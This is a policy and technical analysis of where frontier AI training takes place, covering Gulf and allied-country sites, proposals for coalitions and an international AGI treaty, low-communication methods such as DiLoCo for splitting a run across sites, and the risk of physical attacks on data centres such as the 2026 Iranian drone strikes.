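Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centres makes the Gulf's offer riskier to accept. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, sees the uncertainty over American policy as an advantage for the Gulf's own technology companies. Saudi and Emirati companies may gain customers this way, but that would not mean American developers were training their best models there.

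### What companies say the foreign sites are for

Faster access to power explains why a company might train abroad, but the best-documented foreign site, Stargate UAE, is intended primarily for inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the Emirates to the world's most advanced AI models. A host government would probably want this for its money. Humain's target of 6 gigawatts is a measure of computing capacity and doesn't specify whether the chips will be used for training or inference.

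The evidence of training is better for American sites. Epoch AI has studied building speeds at US facilities where companies have confirmed training clusters or there is strong evidence of them, including sites that Amazon, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft use. The study doesn't cover foreign sites, so it can't rule out training abroad. But judging by public statements, Stargate UAE, the foreign site most often cited as a sign that frontier training is leaving the United States, is probably mainly for other work.

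A site's purpose can change after it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a company uses its newest chips for training, moves them to inference as they age, and replaces them after about four years. Stargate UAE's first phase will be big enough for a large training run, if OpenAI chooses to do one there. A government that wants to know whether frontier training happens there can't rely on the opening announcement and would need to check again whenever new chips arrive.

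### Why Chinese developers train abroad

China has electricity and land but not enough good chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and judge that it has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. Export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies for use in China, but those companies can rent the same chips abroad and use them remotely.

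The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a company's own account. Given this report and Bresnick's finding about inference, some serious Chinese training probably takes place abroad, but neither shows how much, or whether it includes the largest runs.

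American and Chinese companies go abroad for different reasons, so different policies would influence them. Faster permits in Texas might persuade an American developer to build there instead of in Abu Dhabi, but they wouldn't affect a Chinese company's decision to rent chips in Malaysia. The Chinese company would have less reason to go abroad if Washington let Nvidia sell better chips to China, or if China made enough good chips itself. Washington could also try to block the rentals, as the abandoned Diffusion Rule would partly have done.

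## The case for spreading sites among allied states

Companies look abroad for electricity and capital. Some researchers think the US government should also want some training sites built abroad, provided they are in allied countries. Others think those allies should build sites without the United States. Some proposals aim for resilience, so that losing one site or one country would not stop the work. Others aim for shared control, so that several governments could steer or halt training. Spreading sites might also let several governments know what the models can do. Any of these benefits can exist without the others. If one American company ran ten sites in ten countries, its work might be hard to stop, but the host governments might know little about what its models could do.

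### A loose coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to share the construction of sites through "a loose network of partners". They don't propose a central body, and partners wouldn't have to agree on every point of AI policy. Companies would still choose most of the sites. Governments would help by speeding up permits, making cross-border investment easier and exempting one another from tariffs. The paper accepts some construction in the Gulf but warns against relying on it, because of the region's wars and its governments' ties to China.

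Allies could supply what the United States is short of. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun and land. China generates about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and the United States about 4,300, but the United States, its main allies and India together generate well over China's total. Allies could also give developers an alternative to Gulf capital, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

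Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect voters to accept data centres more readily if a coalition shares the burden, so that no country has to carry all of it. This is the least convincing part of their argument. People in Hill County, Texas, object to the data centre near them, and building another in Finland helps them only if it replaces theirs.

The paper's only claim about resilience is that a network of facilities is safer than a single point of failure. That seems right for inference, which companies already spread over many sites. Whether it holds for training depends on how much each run relies on one site.

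The argument about influence is more developed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that the countries where developers are based have the first claim to set the rules, but that host states will also have a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must carry out and which uses are allowed. A company with a data centre in the country is easier to inspect and bargain with than one serving customers from another continent. They admit that a host doesn't automatically control the models trained on its soil. A host that could insist on evaluations might learn what a model can do if it also insisted on seeing the results, but this is an inference, and the paper gives no example of a host using a data centre in this way.

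The paper also compares computing power with oil. A country or bloc that hosted a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. The paper argues that even a single-digit share would be enough to do real damage, if the hosts could credibly take it offline.

The comparison with OPEC works fairly well for inference, because computing time can't be stored and a shutdown would affect customers immediately. It works less well for training, since the developer would still have its finished models. OPEC's members also mostly own their oil, whereas American companies would own many of the chips in allied countries. The European Union already has less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, and it is hard to see what it could gain by threatening to switch it off, since many of the customers who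 lost service would probably be European. Any leverage the allies gained would also come from the same dependence that Brookings warned Washington about.

The coalition is mainly a plan for building more capacity than China, though it also offers some resilience and gives host countries some influence. Helping partner governments see what frontier AI can do would be a by-product at best. The paper suggests common rules on transparency and incident reporting, which would help. It also suggests that partners recognise one another's safety tests, so that developers needn't repeat them in every country. But a government that accepted a foreign test might learn only whether the model passed, without seeing the evidence.

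### A treaty project

The philosopher William MacAskill sketches a much more binding arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A group of governments would together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

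The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise do.

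Members would promise to get the project's approval before training any model outside it with more than 10^27 operations. That limit is only twice the computation used for Grok 4, so the largest training runs have probably passed it already. The project could change it.

The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them, with the rest going to countries that joined or bought in later. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four of the allied founders could therefore block the United States on a major decision, though the allies could never outvote it.

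MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres once AGI exists. To guard against this, he would put half the computing power in other founding countries and give every founder's leader access to shut-off switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

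For the last safeguard, he suggests Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders, the project would choose a random degree-five polynomial curve and use its height at zero as the secret key. Each founder would get a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and therefore the key, but with only five points, every possible key would remain equally likely.

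This protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to train or run a model, so a government that seized a working site might still be able to copy them unless special hardware kept them hidden. Using the switches to stop the site wouldn't remove any copy already made.

All of these arrangements concern control. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't explicitly give founders a right to see test results. It is fairly safe to infer that they would need one, because a government can't sensibly vote on deploying a model, or decide when to shut down a data centre, without knowing what the model can do. There is a precedent in the original Intelsat, whose members received free access to inventions, technical data and information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

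If the AGI project followed that precedent, nine governments would learn about its models, including unreleased ones. Since members would do their largest training runs inside the project, each founder could get a nearly complete picture of frontier AI outside China. Spreading sites under such a treaty would give several governments the same broad view rather than a fragment each, because their access would come from the treaty, not from hosting data centres.

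MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and says its details are almost certainly wrong. In a footnote to another copy, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have fairly muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe.

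### Middle powers on their own

The third proposal leaves out both the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published at Oxford, addresses countries that have researchers, data and computers but can't stay at the frontier alone. American or Chinese suppliers may restrict or cut off these countries' access to their models, but countries that avoid those models may fall behind economically and militarily. The paper's 29 authors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, think these countries should train frontier models together.

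Their own figures show how far behind these countries are. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the United States had the computing power of 1,079,000 H100s, those in China had 231,000, and those in the other six G7 countries had a combined 79,000. If all 79,000 worked on one run at a third of their top speed, they could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 16 weeks. But Colossus 2 alone now has almost 19 times as much computing power as the six countries' known clusters had then.

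The authors expected more chips soon. The European Union plans up to five "AI Gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which the blueprint said would open in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction hadn't begun. If all five opened on time, with chips as fast as H100s, together they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 17 days. But if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a leading run in 2027 will be 25 times as large and would take the five sites 14 months. Newer chips would shorten that, perhaps by half or more, but all five sites would still have to work on the same run.

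The blueprint projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. These figures may well be too low, since the blueprint projects $1.1 billion for a leading run in 2026 but notes that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership needn't match American spending. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They would concentrate on making models reliable enough for sensitive work. They also hope to attract researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that number overstates how many could be drawn back, because it includes people who left for California long ago.

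Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, calls himself a critic of the idea that middle powers need their own frontier AI. He concedes that the evidence increasingly favours it, because the frontier seems so important and the United States so volatile, but he still thinks these countries are badly set up to compete. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises them to build enough capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, rather than try to do everything themselves.

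The blueprint only partly supports spreading sites. It proposes "a few core facilities", fewer than the number of member states, because researchers need to work together. Other sites could contribute computing power, but the authors expect chips housed together to keep a small performance advantage. They want the partnership to avoid depending on data centres that are outside the member countries or foreign-owned, though it could rent some at first.

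Most members would therefore have no core site. They would get access to the models through licences, perhaps in proportion to what they had contributed, and could regularly receive the project's research findings. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to promising that all members could see what the models can do, wherever the chips were. Its main aim, though, is independence from foreign suppliers. Members would learn what their own model could do, but nothing about unreleased models in California or Hangzhou. If the project succeeded, it would also create a frontier developer that Washington had no legal power over. These last points are inferences, since the blueprint doesn't discuss what governments know about one another's models.

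So far, middle powers have pooled resources only on a much smaller scale. Canada is joining the EU's supercomputer programme as part of a wider partnership (McLauchlan 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). The largest European public machine named in the blueprint, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 chips.

### Leaks, delay and American reluctance

More members mean more officials who know secrets and more buildings to guard, which MacAskill lists among the drawbacks of his own plan. A thief may not have to break in. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent a neighboring server.

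One reply is to keep the membership small and start with countries that already share intelligence. Another is to tier the membership. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest full technical access for a few founders and less for everyone else, and *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European-led project, also proposes tiers to protect sensitive technology. Splitting the key among the founders helps too, because a spy who obtained one founder's part would learn nothing from it.

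These are good ways to protect weights, but tiers also reduce the information all members share, because they give some members less. Intelsat had this problem on a small scale, as American arms-export rules made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite systems. AGI would have far more military uses, so the United States would have more reason to withhold information.

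Joint projects can also be slow, and MacAskill fears that bureaucracy would let competitors overtake the project or lead to bad decisions about dangerous systems. Intelsat is an encouraging example, since its first agreements took only two years to negotiate and its first satellite launched eight months later. But the talks went quickly partly because Europe had no satellite technology to bargain with. The United States now depends on its allies for chips and chipmaking machines, which Forethought expects to slow negotiations. Frontier training runs are also growing so fast that even two years is a long time.

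The Gigafactories are a less encouraging example. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting them, and OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, and the Commission still hadn't issued its formal call for proposals. Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid this kind of delay by giving the project's managers considerable freedom under the members' oversight. The loose coalition mostly avoids it because its members don't have to decide together what to train.

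American reluctance is harder to overcome. When Trump threatened to tax foreign data centres, his only example was in Finland, the sort of country the coalition is meant for. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States would gain from helping its allies build data centres, since those allies might otherwise make deals with Beijing or form their own bloc. They regard Pax Silica, a Trump administration initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries, as a start, but suspect that its plans for data centres may focus largely on the Gulf.

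MacAskill's plan would require much more, because foreign leaders could shut down data centres in Texas. He admits that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". In a milder version, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The allies could then withdraw their share of the computing power, but the United States could carry on with the rest.

MacAskill thinks Washington might still join to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Such threats are hard to imagine now, and he expects them to become plausible mainly if governments come to believe AGI is close. The United States founded Intelsat without much pressure from its allies, because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. A secret training project would offer less of that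 prestige.

The middle powers could start their project without American permission, but they would need American chips. The blueprint assumes they could keep buying them. A US administration that disliked the project could restrict those sales, as the Diffusion Rule would have done for many countries.

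## Can one training run be split between countries?

The five planned European Gigafactories could approach the size of a leading training run only if they all worked on the same model. MacAskill's treaty project would also have to split the work between countries to train one model on all its chips at once, because half of them would be outside the United States. Other ways of spreading training are much easier. OpenAI could train one model in Texas and the next in Abu Dhabi with the methods it already uses. It could also start training a model in one country and finish in another, since the weights are a file that takes minutes to copy. New methods matter only when sites in different countries work on the same model at the same time, and the main difficulty then is the connection between them.

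### How several sites train one model

The simplest way to share a run is data parallelism, which developers already use within large data centres. With two sites, each step of training goes like this:

1. Both sites start with identical copies of the weights.
2. The developer divides the next batch of text between them, in proportion to their computing power.
3. Each site runs its share through its own copy and calculates how every weight should change. This list of changes, called the gradient, has one number for each weight, so it is as long as the model itself.
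4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Both sites apply the averaged change. Their copies are now identical again, and the next batch can begin.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. But at every step, which may last only a few seconds, the sites have to exchange a set of data as big as the model, and any site that finishes early must wait for the others.

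### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for much longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for up to about 500 steps, then works out how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point. The sites average these differences:

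Δ = (1/M) × Σ (starting weights − site's new weights)

Here M is the number of sites, and the sum runs over all of them. Subtracting Δ from the starting weights would give the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update keeps some of the direction of earlier ones, and this makes the final model much better. Every site then starts the next round from the same new weights.

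When sites train separate copies of a model and exchange updates only periodically, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the computation is not the same as training at one site. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. The loss should be smaller for two or three countries with one big site each.

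Later versions send less data and spread it more evenly over time. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. Developers can also round the numbers they send. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which rounding from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

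Decoupled DiLoCo keeps one broken or slow site from holding up all the others, which could happen in earlier versions of DiLoCo. Each site sends its fragments to a central program called the syncer, which can proceed with fragments from just one site. The syncer waits briefly for more, merges whatever has arrived, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that has been away for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

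The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight groups, Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of the computing time useful, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could drop failed chips and carry on. The resulting models did about equally well on tests. But they had at most 9 billion weights, and at that size, losing a third of the computing power might not clearly affect test scores. The results therefore don't show whether the two methods would produce equally good frontier models.

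### What the connection has to carry

Suppose OpenAI wanted to share a run between Abilene and Abu Dhabi. The model has a trillion weights, each number in the gradient takes four bytes, and the link carries 400 gigabits a second. Each site then has to send 4 terabytes, or 32,000 gigabits, at every exchange:

32,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 80 seconds

If a step takes five seconds to compute, the chips would spend about 94% of their time waiting.

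DiLoCo makes this manageable. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) trained a model across several countries and, in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe reducing the data exchanged by up to 2,000 times. Exchanging every 500 steps accounts for a factor of 500, and sending one byte per number instead of four accounts for the remaining factor of four. In the example, this brings the average down to 0.04 seconds per step.

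The 2,000-fold figure often attached to INTELLECT-1 comes from smaller experiments, according to *INTELLECT–1*, the launch announcement from Prime Intellect, which organised the run. INTELLECT-1 itself exchanged updates every 100 steps, for a 400-fold reduction. That would bring the average in the example to 0.2 seconds per step, still only 4% of a five-second step.

The sum leaves out several things:

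- **More sites.** With the usual method, in which N sites pass data around a ring, each site sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient. For two sites this is exactly one gradient, as in the example. For eight it is 1.75, and the 80 seconds become 140.
- **Smaller numbers.** Many developers send two bytes per weight, which would halve the 80 seconds before any other saving.
- **Bursts.** An average of 0.04 seconds really means a 20-second exchange every 500 steps. The sites have to stop for it unless they use something like Streaming DiLoCo.
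- **Rejoining.** A site that has lost its state must download about three times the model's size before it can help again. That takes four minutes in the example.
- **Lost quality.** The link may be fast enough and the model still come out worse than one trained at a single site.

Real connections can also be much slower than advertised. The INTELLECT-1 sites had links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second. They computed for 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates. The exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds with Asia as well. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights, so 469 seconds implies a working speed of about 0.3 gigabits a second. Even with sites in all three regions, the chips were computing 83% of the time.

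### A design for 10 gigawatts

A company with enough money can also keep ordinary data parallelism and build a much faster network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes such a network for a 10-gigawatt run, which would use 100 times as much computation as Grok 4. The network would link 23 data centres in the eastern United States, located near gas power plants with spare capacity, through 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

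The imagined model has 72 trillion weights. Epoch AI estimates that batches could grow to about 1.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) before larger ones stopped helping much. At that batch size, training on 2,000 trillion tokens would take 1.8 million steps, and each step would have to take less than about five seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows a twentieth of that time, or a quarter of a second, for the exchange.

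At two bytes per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits a second could carry it in 0.19 seconds. Travel around the network adds 0.024 seconds, so the exchange just fits in the time available. In the worst case, the run would take 105 days instead of 100.

The network linking the data centres would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the chips would cost another $150 billion or so. Getting permits and doing the engineering would be harder than raising the money. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link distant ones mainly when they want more than about 10 gigawatts of power.

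No company was close to that scale in late November 2026. The design has roughly 7.5 gigawatts for computing, while the five largest known sites had 4.4 gigawatts combined. But training runs may outgrow a single site sooner than this comparison suggests. In 100 days at a third of its top speed, Colossus 2 could do about 17 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will pass that amount in 2027. Developers would then need bigger sites, better chips or several sites at once, and an American developer would presumably link its American sites first.

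All 23 sites in the design are in one country, but the engineering doesn't require that. The same network could run from Illinois to Ontario, or from France to Poland. An ocean is a bigger obstacle. MAREA, an Atlantic cable that Epoch AI mentions, carries 200 terabits a second. Even if the developer had the whole cable, the gradient would take almost six seconds to cross it, which is longer than the training step. If the sites used DiLoCo and exchanged data every 100 steps, the same traffic, spread evenly over time, would fill just over 1% of the cable. So with enough fibre, a very large run can probably be split across a land border using existing methods, but splitting it across an ocean would require low-communication training such as DiLoCo.

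### What companies have done so far

Companies have already trained some frontier models across more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the companies haven't published how far apart the data centres were. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 in a few neighbouring buildings.

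Companies have tested or planned training over longer distances. Nvidia tried training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, farther than Paris is from Berlin. Microsoft is building a network to train models across distant regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that the network could combine data centres around the world and carry up to 400 terabits a second. That is about a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design needs on each link.

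Google DeepMind has published the most detailed test of low-communication training by a frontier developer. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. The technical paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a serious conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth.

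None of these companies seems to have announced a frontier training run that crossed a national border. The runs known to have done so come from projects in which many independent contributors pool their chips over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training, and use "distributed" for a single organisation training across several sites. The best-documented decentralised run is INTELLECT-1, which lasted 42 days in late 2024 and spanned five countries on three continents, but never used more than 112 H100s at once.

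A much larger run was already under way by late December 2025. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 72 billion weights, and calls its training the largest of its kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and about 17 contributors took part in a typical round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Each contributor sent only the largest changes in its weights, rounded to two bits, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This cut the data sent in each exchange 146-fold, on top of the saving from exchanging only every 30 steps.

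Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Its training took about 5×10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for every token. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year. If that and the frontier's own growth continued at the same rates, it would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. But Epoch doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade, and it doesn't expect frontier companies to adopt the approach, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

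That doubt applies to volunteers with ordinary internet connections. A company or a group of governments with a large site in each of two countries would already have the chips and could rent a far better link. No one has tested whether low-communication methods still work well on a model a hundred times bigger than the ones in these experiments. An American developer with a gigawatt at home has little reason to try splitting a run with a site in Abu Dhabi, since it could give that site separate work. The Gigafactories have a stronger reason to try.

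The second stage of training is easier to split between sites, because much of the work is producing answers for a program to score. This is inference, so scattered sites can do it without constantly exchanging data, using weights that are a few updates old. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model this way over a global network. According to Epoch AI, the sites producing answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they don't know whether the scattered training was the cause. As developers put more computation into this stage, they could move more of it abroad without DiLoCo.

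### What each site holds

Most of these methods put the whole model at every site, but the model itself can also be split between sites. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers, runs its part of the computation and passes the intermediate results to the next site. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet. It divided the model into seven parts and compressed the traffic between them about a hundredfold. About 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips, took part over 40 days.

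| Method | What a site holds | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the weights | A full gradient at every step |
| DiLoCo | A full copy, slightly different at each site between exchanges | The change in its weights, every 100 steps or so |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | A full copy, with another set of shared weights at the syncer | Fragments of its weights |
| Pipeline parallelism, as in Agora | One part of the model | Intermediate results for every piece of text |
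| Producing answers for the second stage | A full copy, perhaps a few updates old | Answers |

A site can also hold only updates. In the Covenant-72B run, contributors put their updates in online storage for the others to download. A single update is of little use alone, but anyone who has an earlier copy of the weights and every merged update since then can compute the current model, as the contributors do to keep their own copies up to date.

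If a developer split a training run between two countries using data parallelism or DiLoCo, each country would have a complete copy of the model within its borders. How much each government could learn from that copy would depend on its access to the chips.

Pipeline parallelism could split a training run between countries, with each country training only some of the model's layers. This might also help with a weakness in MacAskill's plan, which leaves readable weights on the chips during training, because seizing one country's sites would yield only part of the model. Training would be slower, though. Agora achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, with a model far smaller than any frontier one. Someone must also keep backups. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the full weights, but their company, Pluralis, ran the services that saved the state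 of the run, so it could presumably have assembled the full weights.

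## Does spreading sites make training harder to destroy?

A developer that trains one model at several sites can keep training after losing a site, if it uses a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo. But it can preserve the model without a second training site by storing copies elsewhere. For a model with a trillion weights, sending everything needed to restart the run takes under three hours over a ten-gigabit connection. If the developer sends out a copy several times a day, it would lose less than a day's progress in a fire at the site.

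The fire would also destroy the site's chips, cooling and power supply, which could take a year or more to replace. Extra sites are useful mainly because they let the developer keep training in the meantime.

### How long a large site would be out of action

Frontier training sites are hard to hide and can't move. They also depend on equipment outside the computer halls. Brookings points out that damage to the cooling, transformers or generators can shut down a large cluster even if every chip survives. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds the local power, water and data lines to the list.

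Published estimates of repair times are few and rough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit to an AI data centre worth about $2 billion. When asked how long the site would take to recover from an attack on a key component, its head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least."

That is one person's guess about one kind of damage, but delivery times for spare parts make it plausible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that the wait for transformers has grown from under a year to more than four years, though elsewhere it gives the wait as more than two years. According to the report, only two American plants can make the largest transformers. Harris and Harris think emergency government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

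If an attack damaged a data centre beyond repair, the developer would have to rebuild it. According to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), the shell of a very large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, and the whole project takes four to six years where grid connections are slow. Rebuilding a site that kept its grid connection should take closer to 18 to 24 months.

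Even the shorter repair times are long for frontier AI. If the leading training runs grow fivefold a year, they more than double in size in six months.

The harm to a developer from losing a site also depends on the share of its computing power there. Developers don't publish this, but Epoch AI's site data allow a rough guess. Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, so Colossus 2 probably holds most of SpaceXAI's computing power for its own models. Anthropic looks less exposed because it uses both that older site and New Carlisle in Indiana.

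The United States as a whole is even less exposed. Five different companies own its five largest sites, and Colossus 2 has only 30% of their combined computing power. Losing Colossus 2 could ruin SpaceXAI's plans for a year without stopping American frontier training.

### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating against the American and Israeli attack that had begun the war in February. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Banks, payment companies and other businesses in the region lost digital services.

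Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres designed to be close enough to take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the standard recovery plans failed because several zones were lost at once.

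On 3 March, Fortune (2026) reported that recovery work in the Emirates was making progress. But in April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline.

According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and didn't expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that the company had three sites in Bahrain and could not restart several of them. The damage there exceeded what AWS had designed its back-up arrangements to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

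After six and a half months, some of the sites were no closer to reopening. That makes the security chief's "six months at least" look about right, or even optimistic, for a site in a war zone. The comparison is rough because continued fighting probably slowed the repairs, and these were cloud data centres with no known role in frontier training. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, often by using back-ups, but those whose only copy was at an affected site lost it.

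RUSI, a London defence think tank, judges it highly likely in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati sites. It suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, find out whether the sites supported enemy forces, and disrupt daily life. About a month after the attacks on Amazon, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute.

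### Five sites instead of one

A simple calculation shows what a developer gains by spreading its chips. Suppose that any site has a 10% chance of going out of action during a training run. The figure is invented, since nobody has published a reliable one. If a developer has *n* sites and each one's risk, *p*, is independent of the others:

chance of losing every site = pⁿ

chance of losing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

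With five equal sites, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 0.001%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 41%. These figures assume that the risks to each site are independent. The last column of the table instead includes a 5% chance of a war that disables all five sites, plus enough separate risk to keep each site's total at 10%.

| Outcome during the run | One site | Five independent sites | Five sites in one war zone |
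|---|---|---|---|
| Lose everything | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Lose more than half the chips | 10% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Lose at least one site | 10% | 41% | 27.5% |
| Average share of chips lost | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Spreading the chips across sites makes losing all of them less likely but losing some of them more likely, without reducing the average loss. Most developers would probably accept that trade, because a company can survive losing a fifth of its chips more easily than losing all of them.

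Some training methods stop when a site fails, while others can continue without it. A run that needs all five sites has a 41% chance of being interrupted, compared with 10% for a run at a single site. The developer can usually restart from a saved copy on the four remaining sites, but the run will finish later. If a site fails halfway through a 100-day run, the second half takes 62.5 days instead of 50, plus the time to reorganise the work. A method that tolerates lost sites avoids most of the reorganising, but the run still slows down because it has fewer chips.

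In the last column, the chance of losing everything is 5,000 times what it would be if the risks were independent. Adding more sites barely helps, because even fifty sites in the same war zone would face a 5% chance of a war that disables them all. Under a milder assumption, war has a 10% chance of happening and each site has an even chance of surviving it. If each site's total risk is still 10%, the chance of losing all five is about 0.3%, far lower than 5% but still about 300 times the independent figure.

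Amazon's losses look much more like the last column than the one before it. Its zones were separate enough to protect against a fire in one building, but one enemy could reach all of them on the same morning.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a possible target. It included a map of the supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked during the war.

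By then, Emirati officials were already reviewing their original plan to build the whole 5-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the sites in the new network will probably have drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling equipment. Officials are also considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north.

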